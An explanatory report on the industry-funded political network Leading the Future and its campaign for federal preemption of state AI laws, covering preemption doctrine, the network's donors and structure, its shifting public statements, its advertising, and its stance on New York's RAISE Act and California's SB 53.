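# Leading the Future and federal preemption of state AI laws

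## What preemption is, and who runs Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of American political spending groups that supports candidates friendly to the artificial intelligence industry and opposes candidates who want to regulate it more tightly. It started in August 2025. Most of its money comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network campaigns for one set of federal AI rules in place of separate rules in each state. That requires preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Some forms of preemption displace more state law than others, and they leave an AI company with very different duties.

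### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on one sentence in Article VI of the Constitution, the Supremacy Clause. The clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them, whatever state law provides (Justia, *Article VI of the U.S. Constitution*). It contains no test for when a federal law and a state law conflict, so the Supreme Court has worked that out case by case. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress by three of its research attorneys, divides the resulting case law into express and implied preemption.

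Express preemption is the simpler kind. Congress writes a clause saying which state laws it displaces, and courts read the wording closely. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject reaches furthest. In one case, such a clause stopped a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertised fares. "Covering" is narrower, because it displaces a state rule only if the federal rule largely takes in the same subject. A third common wording bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's slaughterhouse rules under such a clause, even though a slaughterhouse could have obeyed both the state and federal rules.

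The choice of noun in an AI bill could settle whether an injured person may still sue under state law. The Supreme Court normally reads "requirements" in a preemption clause to include the duties that judges enforce in negligence suits. But it decided that a boat safety statute preempting "a law or regulation" still allowed those suits.

Even without such a clause, a court may find a state law preempted because it conflicts with federal law. The clearest conflict is when no one could comply with both laws. The Supreme Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. Under a looser test, a state law is preempted if it is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and the Court held that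 a state lawsuit over a missing airbag would defeat that purpose. Congress can also regulate a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room to regulate, as it has with nuclear safety, and then even a state rule that matches the federal one is preempted.

Implied preemption is an unreliable way to displace state laws. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' ordinary powers, but Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, and lower courts have disagreed since a 2016 decision about whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon the obstacle test, though this was a minority view when the primer appeared. An industry that wants to displace state AI laws therefore has good reason to ask Congress to preempt them expressly.

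### One incident under four federal laws

Suppose a state requires an AI developer to report a serious incident, say a model that helped an intruder into a hospital's network, within 3 days. Congress then acts. In three of the four cases below, it passes its own reporting law, which allows 15 days. In the first it passes no reporting law at all. (The example is invented, and it assumes that the state and federal reports go to different agencies.)

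| What Congress enacts | The state's 3-day rule | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium without federal rules | Unenforceable while the moratorium lasts | No report to either government |
| Ceiling of 15 days | Displaced | Federal report by day 15 |
| Floor of 15 days | Stands | State report by day 3, federal report by day 15 |
| Ceiling of 15 days, with a carve-out that covers the state rule | Stands | State report by day 3, federal report by day 15 |

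A moratorium is a federal ban, usually for a fixed period, on enforcing or passing state AI laws, with or without federal rules to replace them. If Congress paired the moratorium with its 15-day law, the developer would have to file the federal report but nothing with the state. Without such a law, the developer would not have to report to anyone, at least under AI-specific reporting law. In 2025, Congress came close to adopting a moratorium without federal rules. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) reproduces the clause, which would have stopped states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Under that wording, a state could have kept its statute on the books but could not have enforced it.

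Hung argues that the clause strained the constitutional limits of preemption because it shut out state law whether or not any federal rule conflicted with it. The argument has some merit, since the Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state governments, so a preemption clause has to work as a rule about private parties. But courts apply that requirement fairly leniently. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also reads like an order to the states, and the Supreme Court has treated it as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. Congress passed that act to loosen regulation, so it has displaced state law before without putting heavy federal rules in its place. The airline act was part of a wider federal scheme for the industry, though, while the AI clause would have had none behind it. The clause never became law, so no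 court had to rule on it.

A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not make stricter. If the federal deadline for reporting is 15 days, for example, a state may not set a 3-day deadline. A developer could meet both by reporting on day 2, but under a clause like the one in the slaughterhouse case, the state deadline would still be preempted. The Court has read two statutes with this kind of wording to allow state requirements that match the federal ones, and to let states add a right to damages that federal law lacks. The state in the example could therefore probably change its deadline to 15 days and keep enforcing it.

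With a floor, Congress sets a minimum and leaves stricter state rules in force. Duke University (2022) describes it as an express preemption clause with a second clause that preserves stricter state law. ChangeLab Solutions explains that the federal Clean Water Act works this way, overriding state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and permitting those that protect more. Developers in a state that allowed 30 days to report would still have to meet the federal 15-day deadline, but a state could require them to report within 3 days. A company working nationwide would therefore still face differing state rules. If ten states chose ten different deadlines shorter than 15 days, the company would have to track all ten, which critics of state AI laws call a patchwork.

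The carve-out in the last row is a category of state law that a preemption clause does not override. Lawyers call the provision that creates it a savings clause. Whether a state rule survives depends on whether it fits the category. If Congress carves out child safety, and the state's reporting law covers only incidents that harm children, the 3-day deadline survives. It is much less clear whether the carve-out would protect a general reporting law that covers some incidents involving children. Even a state law that seems to fit may be preempted. The car safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause for lawsuits under state common law, but the Court still found the airbag suit preempted because it was an obstacle to the federal regulators' plan.

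Congress might also pass its 15-day law without a preemption clause. The state would then have the stronger argument on impossibility, since a developer could report early, unless the federal law barred some early reports, perhaps to protect an investigation. The obstacle test is less predictable. A developer could argue that Congress chose 15 days so that companies would investigate before reporting, and *Geier* would support that argument. The state would cite *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), where the Court allowed a suit over a rear seatbelt because giving carmakers a choice of belts had not been a significant federal aim. The developer's duty would be uncertain until a court examined why Congress chose 15 days.

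Leading the Future says it wants a "national framework", a phrase that fits several of these laws. The phrase means a single set of federal rules, but leaves open how much state law they would preempt.

### The people and groups in the network

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported Leading the Future's launch on August 25, 2025. In its launch release, which Georgia CEO published as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group claimed more than $100 million in initial commitments and listed as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI was not on the list. The Brockmans give as individuals, which headlines about an "OpenAI super PAC" tend to obscure. By February 2026 the total had passed $125 million, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026).

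Two political consultants run Leading the Future, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that works for much of the Republican leadership in Congress, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, both Democrats. Vlasto is also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors.

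Like Fairshake, the network splits its spending by party. The lead committee, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes it on. Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that each received $5 million from the lead committee in the first quarter of 2026, and that another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. In the second quarter the two federal affiliates got $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

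The nonprofit, Build American AI, followed two months after the launch. Its executive director is Nathan Leamer. In August 2026 it announced a campaign in favor of data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and another super PAC called Building the Future. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the nonprofit held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states, and planned to expand as legislatures drafted bills for 2027. The network's willingness to work through state policy on data centers seems slightly at odds with its demand for uniform federal rules.

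### What each kind of group may do

Think Big, American Mission, Building the Future and the lead committee are all super PACs. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections and a follow-up case, *SpeechNow*, opened the way for committees that pool such money. A super PAC may take contributions of any size from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC*, it may not contribute to a federal candidate, whether in cash, in goods and services, or through advertising coordinated with the campaign. That leaves mostly independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate without coordination.

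According to the law firm guide from Political Law Briefing (2026), coordination rules bar a super PAC from spending at a candidate's request or suggestion, planning its advertising with non-public information from the campaign, or republishing the campaign's materials. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give to a super PAC.

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not always appear. When Leading the Future sends $10 million to Think Big, the donor listed for that transfer is Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a project that tracks political spending, argues that these layers obscure where the funds come from. That complaint is only partly fair for the super PACs, because Leading the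 Future's own reports name Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, so anyone can trace the money by checking a second filing.

The complaint has more force against Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that may campaign on issues and generally need not name its donors. According to the launch release, such groups would develop policy, score legislators' records, organize supporters and answer critics, while the super PACs would support candidates. When the nonprofit started, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described a plan to spend eight figures by the following spring on advertising for federal rather than state regulation.

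Some of Build American AI's funding is public because Leading the Future, as a super PAC, has to report what it pays out. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. The transfers to affiliates that Axios lists for the first half of 2026 all went to political committees. Yet the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash by the end of August. The public record does not show who supplied most of it, so any account of who pays for the network's campaign on state AI laws is missing a large part.

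### The question for the evidence

Observers disagree about what Leading the Future's money is for. Citation Needed puts preemption first, describing a network that resists stricter regulation "chiefly by pushing a single federal framework" over stronger state rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political camps around AI, also lists a single preemptive federal law among the network's core beliefs. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) repeats Hashim's blunter assessment from the launch, that the aim was to "discourage AI regulation". In that view, preemption is a means to that end, useful because states are passing the AI laws.

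In principle, the two readings can be distinguished by which federal laws the group would accept. A group that cared most about uniformity would accept a demanding federal law as long as it barred states from going further. One that mainly wanted less regulation would prefer a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, and would oppose a strict federal standard even if it preempted every state law. The backers' history fits the second reading better, since Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the ten-year moratorium before the network existed, though a donor's earlier position is only indirect evidence about a group it later funds. The network's own position was unclear. Transformer noted that, as of early 2026, the network had never given concrete details of the national standard it wanted.

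Is preemption the central goal of Leading the Future? If so, does the group want a moratorium, a ceiling or a floor, and which state laws would it exempt from preemption?

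## What the group says it wants

Leading the Future's founding announcement, released in August 2025 and reprinted by Georgia CEO, did not mention preemption or use the phrase "national framework". The group promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda at the federal and state levels". It said it would oppose policies that stifle innovation, help China overtake the United States in AI, or make it harder to bring AI's benefits to the world. These objections could apply to federal as well as state laws. The first operations the group announced were in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

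### The statements in order

At the launch, the group's two leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, complained about differing state laws, telling the Wall Street Journal that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE). The remark ended a sentence that was also about innovation and jobs. On its website, the group described its "ultimate goal" as lasting political infrastructure that would keep AI leadership prominent in US politics and "advance good AI policy", but it did not define good policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC would align with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who took an industry-friendly view of regulation. So at this stage the group had committed itself to fighting burdensome regulation wherever it arose, and had mentioned the variety of state laws only in passing.

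The focus shifted to federal law that autumn with the launch of the nonprofit Build American AI. Its organizers told Axios that it would emphasize federal regulation, and Axios expected it to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI in the states. In their launch statement, the leaders instead promised to publicize the opportunities AI creates and to challenge "misinformation" from ideological groups.

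The network made its most explicit demand on November 24, 2025, when it launched a $10 million campaign. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) describes television, digital and social media advertising, along with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. According to CNBC, the group said it wanted Congress to write a national AI policy that would override a patchwork of state laws, which amounts to preemption. Nathan Leamer, the nonprofit's director, said more mildly that there was public demand for "a uniform national approach to AI". Even that is hard to reconcile with a federal floor, under which state rules could still differ.

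Six days earlier, President Trump had called for "one Federal Standard", and Leamer had posted a photograph of himself at the White House. Republicans in Congress were looking for a must-pass bill that could carry limits on state AI laws, and Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reports that they had revived the idea of a moratorium. Anyone who called a lawmaker's office that week to ask for national action was probably helping Republicans pass whatever text they could. The group did not say publicly whether it would be content with a moratorium.

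It is also unclear who paid for the campaign. The network made its plainest demand for preemption through Build American AI, the only part of the network that does not have to name its donors. Published accounts differ on how much the lead committee had given Build American AI by the end of 2025. Transformer reports $500,000, while NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reports $5 million. Even the larger sum would cover only half of the $10 million campaign.

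The network returned to general language at the end of January 2026, when it announced that it had raised $125 million. Moffatt and Vlasto wrote that leadership in AI would define economic growth and national security, and that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery". Their statement, as quoted by NOTUS, does not mention state or federal rules. NOTUS noted that the super PAC had earlier promised to support candidates from either party who were committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI", and called the phrase an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI laws. The phrase does not by itself imply blocking states, but NOTUS had reason to read it that way after the November campaign.

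In April the two leaders told Axios that they would judge candidates on "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI", one that would create American jobs and protect users, families and communities. In May the group endorsed three House Democrats: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. Vlasto said the group's candidates would work together on a "strong and smart" national framework, and he added the race against China and the safety of children to the framework's purposes. The super PAC probably stated its priorities most directly when it said its main goal is to elect candidates of both parties who support federal AI policy, so that regulation does not fragment state by state (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

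All three of those Democrats had said AI needs regulation, for reasons that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. A candidate evidently does not have to oppose regulation to win the group's support. This is some evidence against the view that the group wants as little regulation as possible, though members of Congress commit to very little when they say in general terms that AI should be regulated.

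Vlasto repeated the demand in July, in an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). He asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI" and called it urgent because companies and consumers were adopting the technology so quickly. About a week later, when new spending reports came out, the group's spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios only that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". In August, Build American AI announced a campaign on a different subject, data centers. Axios reported its message that the country should build the infrastructure to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. The nonprofit praised Governor Greg Abbott of Texas for making data center companies pay for what they consume. Abbott had also restricted the industry by pausing new approvals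 for connecting to the grid until an audit was done.

The group may have taken up preemption in the autumn of 2025 because the White House and Republican leaders had made it look achievable. Or it may have wanted preemption from the start and left it out of a launch release meant to attract donors and Democrats. The second explanation is a little more likely because the group's main backers had earlier supported the ten-year moratorium, but the launch release is weak evidence either way. Since November, national rules have been the only specific policy the group has repeatedly called for. Its other themes, such as innovation, jobs and China, could be used to justify many different policies.

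### What "national framework" leaves open

The group has not said what the federal law would contain, including what duties it would place on AI developers, whether states could go further, and which state laws would survive. The July interview with CNBC did not provide these details either. Transformer searched Build American AI's website in early 2026 and, apart from the privacy policy, found only one mention of regulation, in a template for letters to legislators that included the line "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Representatives of both groups did not address Transformer's questions about the sign-up campaign.

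The framework's effect on state child safety laws depends on the missing text. The group says its framework would protect children. Congress could do that by writing federal child safety rules that displace the state ones, or by exempting child safety from preemption and leaving the state laws in place. In June 2026 both houses of New York's legislature unanimously passed a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm in minors or simulating human relationships with them, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. If the bill became law, New York could enforce it under an exemption for child safety, but perhaps not under a ceiling or a moratorium, though a politician who voted for any of the three could truthfully claim to have supported a national framework.

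The group also praised the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress that puts protecting children first. This praise is only a partial guide to the group's own position, because it does not show which recommendations the group would insist on and which it would trade away.

Some of the group's opponents also accept the idea of a federal standard. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman whose run for Congress the group spent about $8 million to defeat, told CNBC in November 2025 that he strongly agreed there should eventually be a federal AI standard, but he objected to stopping the states before Congress had dealt with the problem. Brad Carson runs Public First Action, a nonprofit whose super PACs support candidates who favor AI regulation and have spent against candidates backed by Leading the Future. He has fought attempts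 at preemption, yet he told CNBC in July 2026 that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." The disagreement is therefore about what federal law would require of the companies in exchange for ending the state rules, and whether the federal duties would begin before the state ones ended. Carson and Bores have stated conditions on both points, but Leading the Future has not.

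Vlasto told CNBC in July that the group was not against state laws, and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law that Bores helped write. CNBC reported that the group began supporting the act only after Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, which brought it closer to California's law.

Vlasto denied only that the group opposes all state AI laws, which is compatible with wanting preemption. Someone can accept a state law as a stopgap and still want Congress to displace it later, and someone who cares mainly about uniformity would have good reason to like a second state law that resembles the first. Vlasto did not tell CNBC whether New York should be able to keep enforcing the RAISE Act once a federal framework exists. By supporting the final act, the group agreed that a government may require AI companies to report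 on safety and may fine them, which is the closest it has come to naming a duty it would accept. It would be natural for the group to support a federal law modeled on the final New York text, but it has not proposed one.

Statements like these are good evidence of what a group is willing to be held to, because a reporter or a politician it endorses can quote its demand for a national framework back at it. They are weaker evidence of what it wants most, because the group can make them without choosing between uniformity and light regulation. It has never said in public whether it would accept a strict federal law that displaced every state law. Its wording also varies with the audience. In November, during a fight in Congress, it told CNBC that it wanted to override state laws. When it endorsed the three Democrats in May, Vlasto spoke of a national framework that would create jobs, win the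 race against China and keep children, users and communities safe. The remarks Axios quoted did not mention state laws. This variation is ordinary political practice, and it makes any single statement a poor guide to which aims the group puts first.

### What the donors have asked for

OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have published more specific positions than the group they are associated with. In March 2025, five months before the group launched, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas on AI policy by proposing a voluntary partnership. AI companies would share what they knew with the federal government and in return get relief from state bills, including preemption of state rules on the security of the most capable models. Companies that joined would be freed from state duties without taking on compulsory federal ones. The proposal resembles a moratorium more than a ceiling,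 although it would have displaced a narrower range of state law than the ten-year clause in Congress.

In a December 2025 roadmap for federal legislation, Andreessen Horowitz proposed that Congress govern how companies develop AI models and preempt state laws on that subject, while states continue to police harmful uses of AI within their borders. For example, a state could still prosecute someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not require the chatbot's developer to write a safety plan. The firm also proposed a national standard requiring developers to disclose basic facts about their models.

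Leading the Future has not adopted Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap as its own, and it may settle for a different bill from the one its donors would write. Where the group has not stated a position, the firm's proposals are still some evidence of what it would support. The firm and its two founders supplied all of the $25 million that the lead committee raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' report on that quarter's filings, and a group so dependent on one source is unlikely to campaign for a law that the source opposes.

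The inference is weaker for OpenAI, which is not a listed donor and has tried to keep its distance. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters in the spring of 2026, "That's not OpenAI." The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, finds this implausible. Its newsletter *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* contends that Lehane conceived the super PAC and had worked with Vlasto on Fairshake, and that a group funded by OpenAI's president must be doing the company's bidding. If that history is right, it would explain a good deal about the group's methods, but it would not show that OpenAI approves the group's policy. OpenAI also lobbies in its own name. The newsletter reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, met House Speaker Mike Johnson in June 2026 about a draft bill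 that would preempt state AI safety laws, but it does not report what Altman asked for.

### What the advertising talks about

Build American AI ran some ads to collect supporters' names. Transformer used Google and Meta data to estimate that these sign-up ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March and had drawn 10 to 12 million views. By then the nonprofit claimed more than 500,000 supporters, so if the ads brought in most of them, each name cost about a dollar. Many of the ads asked people to help American AI "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Others were closer to the stated goal, including one that urged support for "President Trump's call for a national standard" and several that opposed "state-by-state AI rules".

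Another ad read "Congress must act now". Someone who wanted strict controls on AI could have signed up after seeing it, and Transformer points out that ads like this made the nonprofit look like a champion of regulation. Several hundred thousand people signed up, each after seeing one of several quite different messages. The list therefore shows little about public support for preemption, which weakens Leamer's claim of broad demand.

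The paid influencer videos had less to do with preemption. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was behind a campaign paying social media personalities to promote American AI. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes the suggested message as a warning that China's progress could endanger American jobs, data privacy and national security. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) says in a press release that the campaign's vendors sought out "left-of-center" influencers, including some with followers interested in "left-leaning female lifestyle and family", and that the videos did not disclose who had paid for them. According to the press release, a Republican operative answered the request for comment about this left-leaning content.

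The group's leaders have linked China to preemption, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and that Chinese companies would catch up. According to these accounts, though, the influencers were asked to talk about the threat from China, with no mention of state law. A viewer could have come away from the videos more worried about China without learning that there was a debate over which level of government should regulate AI.

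In June 2026 Lorenz and the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, traced a set of anonymous social media accounts to people connected with Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project's summary of their findings describes personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates who wanted stronger oversight of AI, and memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock the industry's critics. It also reports that nearly all of the accounts' amplification came from people affiliated with the super PAC, including Vlasto, and from the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. The Tech Oversight Project, an opponent of the group, claims in its headline that Leading the Future funded the accounts and "false-flag calls for violence", but its text ties the accounts only to "people connected to" the super PAC. If the findings are right, the accounts were meant to discredit people who wanted more regulation,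 apparently whether state or federal. That fits the blunter reading of the group's purpose better than anything its leaders have said on the record. But attacks by anonymous accounts are weak evidence of a policy, and it is not clear who approved them.

Election advertising has even less to do with AI. The Tech Oversight Project began a public library of AI super PAC ads in June 2026, and by August it held more than 175. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the researchers found most of the ads do not discuss or highlight AI. The library also covers super PACs funded by Meta and Google, so the proportion for Leading the Future alone could differ.

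The sponsors can care about AI law even when their ads are about something else. Election ads are meant to win races, so consultants choose whatever subject moves voters in that district. Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, attacked Katie Porter in 2024 without mentioning cryptocurrency. Its sponsors still wanted particular laws from Congress, and the following year they got a major one on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value.

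## Which state AI laws it has opposed or accepted

Vlasto's assurance that Leading the Future is not against state laws rests on a single example, New York's RAISE Act. The group attacked the bill the legislature passed in 2025 but supports the milder act that replaced it. It appears to have taken no public position on the comparable laws in California and Illinois, or on Colorado's law about automated decisions. The evidence on those three laws comes from donors, companies and reporters.

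| Law | The group's position | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Opposed (its own statement, November 2025) | Reporters link its opposition to the bill's strictness |
| New York, final RAISE Act | Supports (its own statement, paraphrased by CNBC, July 2026) | A donor's roadmap would displace the act |
| California, SB 53 | None known | The same donor's roadmap would displace it |
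| Illinois, SB 315 | None known | OpenAI, whose president is a donor, endorsed it |
| Colorado, 2024 act and 2026 replacement | None known | The donor's roadmap might leave some of the replacement in place |

### New York's 2025 bill

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied only to "frontier models", which it defined in two ways. A model qualified if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million in computing. A model also qualified if a developer had distilled it from a frontier model, meaning trained it to imitate one, at a computing cost above $5 million. The duties fell on any company that had trained a frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on such training, regardless of revenue. A start-up that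 had spent that much would have had the same duties as OpenAI, even if it had no sales.

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish it with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a nearly complete copy. The developer also had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It had 72 hours to tell the state if someone stole the model or an important safety control failed, when either event pointed to a greater risk of disaster.

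Most of this was paperwork, but the bill also banned some releases. A developer could not deploy a model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through one of two routes. The first was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the second was an AI system doing something, without meaningful human involvement, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a developer could have followed its own protocol and still have broken the law if a court later decided that the remaining risk was too high.

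The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and could ask a court to order the company to stop. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue.

### The act New York finally adopted

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the agreed text on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

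Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had pressed for changes to the bill, while its sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores a month before Hochul signed the bill. The campaign may have added to the industry's pressure, but the timing alone does not show that it changed the text.

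Much of the new wording came from SB 53, the frontier AI law California had passed a few months earlier, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The table below compares the two New York texts with the California law.

| | New York's 2025 bill | New York's final act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
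| Safety plan | Published protocol, plus safeguards against unreasonable risk | Published framework that the developer must follow | Published framework that the developer must follow |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
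| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Status | Replaced in March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force since January 1, 2026 |

The revenue test helps start-ups most. A young company that spends $150 million training a frontier model and has $50 million in sales would have had to meet every requirement in the 2025 bill. Under the final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it would have to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The act's main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would face no comparable fine for failing to meet its duties.

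The final act kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but made a large concession by narrowing which events must be reported. The 2025 bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) whenever the theft was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final act requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the theft to New York.

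The final act is stricter in a few places. It sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where the 2025 bill required 100, and it adds models that escape their developer's control to the list of dangers. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally. They must also file a statement naming their main owners every two years, and pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will run the program. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's rules could diverge from California's again without a new legislative vote.

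The most important change is who decides what counts as safe enough. Under the 2025 bill, a court could have ruled that a release was unreasonably risky. The final act instead has the developer write its own framework, including the thresholds at which it will act, and lets the attorney general fine it for breaking its own rules. According to the act's findings, the major developers already write and publish such frameworks voluntarily, so for a company like OpenAI, much of the act turns an existing practice into a legal duty. The duty has some value, since a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, but it burdens developers much less than a ban on risky releases would.

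### Why the group changed its position

On November 17, 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target and explained why it opposed the 2025 RAISE Act. In a statement that Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reprints from CNBC, the group's leaders said that Bores had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, and called the act "a clear example of the patchwork". An early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026).

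The group objected that the bill was a burden and that it differed from other states' rules. At the time, California was the only other state with a frontier safety law, and that law was less than two months old.

The group's reasons for supporting the final act are less clear, because the explanation comes from a CNBC reporter, who attributed the support to Hochul's changes. Those changes made the act both lighter and more uniform, and either would have given the group a reason to change its position.

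The remaining differences between the two states' laws help somewhat to distinguish the two motives. New York still requires developers to report an incident within 3 days, while California allows 15. New York also charges developers for the cost of supervision and requires filings about their ownership. A group that insisted on identical rules would have had reason to keep complaining. But the release ban and the $30 million penalty, which could have cost developers the most, were gone. The lighter burden therefore seems the better explanation, though the evidence does not rule out that a rough match with California was also necessary.

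Businesses value a match between state laws for its own sake. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action. Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, also expects the amendment to make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. A company can reuse most of one safety framework in both states, though the deadlines differ.

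The group also gave up little by supporting the act. Vlasto cited it to CNBC in July 2026, months after Hochul had signed the final text and about two weeks after Bores had lost his primary. The group's support would be stronger evidence if it had lobbied for the final act while the legislature was still considering it, or had promised not to seek the act's preemption when Congress writes a federal law. The roadmap from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the group's donors, would probably preempt even the version of the RAISE Act that the group supports.

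### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law written for developers of the most capable models. It has the same two tiers as New York's final act. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, which MultiState notes New York's act does not. Of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, only California's is in force.

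Leading the Future has no known position on SB 53, although its launch release named California among the first states where it would operate. The group was about five weeks old when Newsom signed the law, so its silence then shows little. Its silence since is a little more informative, because it has had more than a year to criticize a law that applies to the whole industry.

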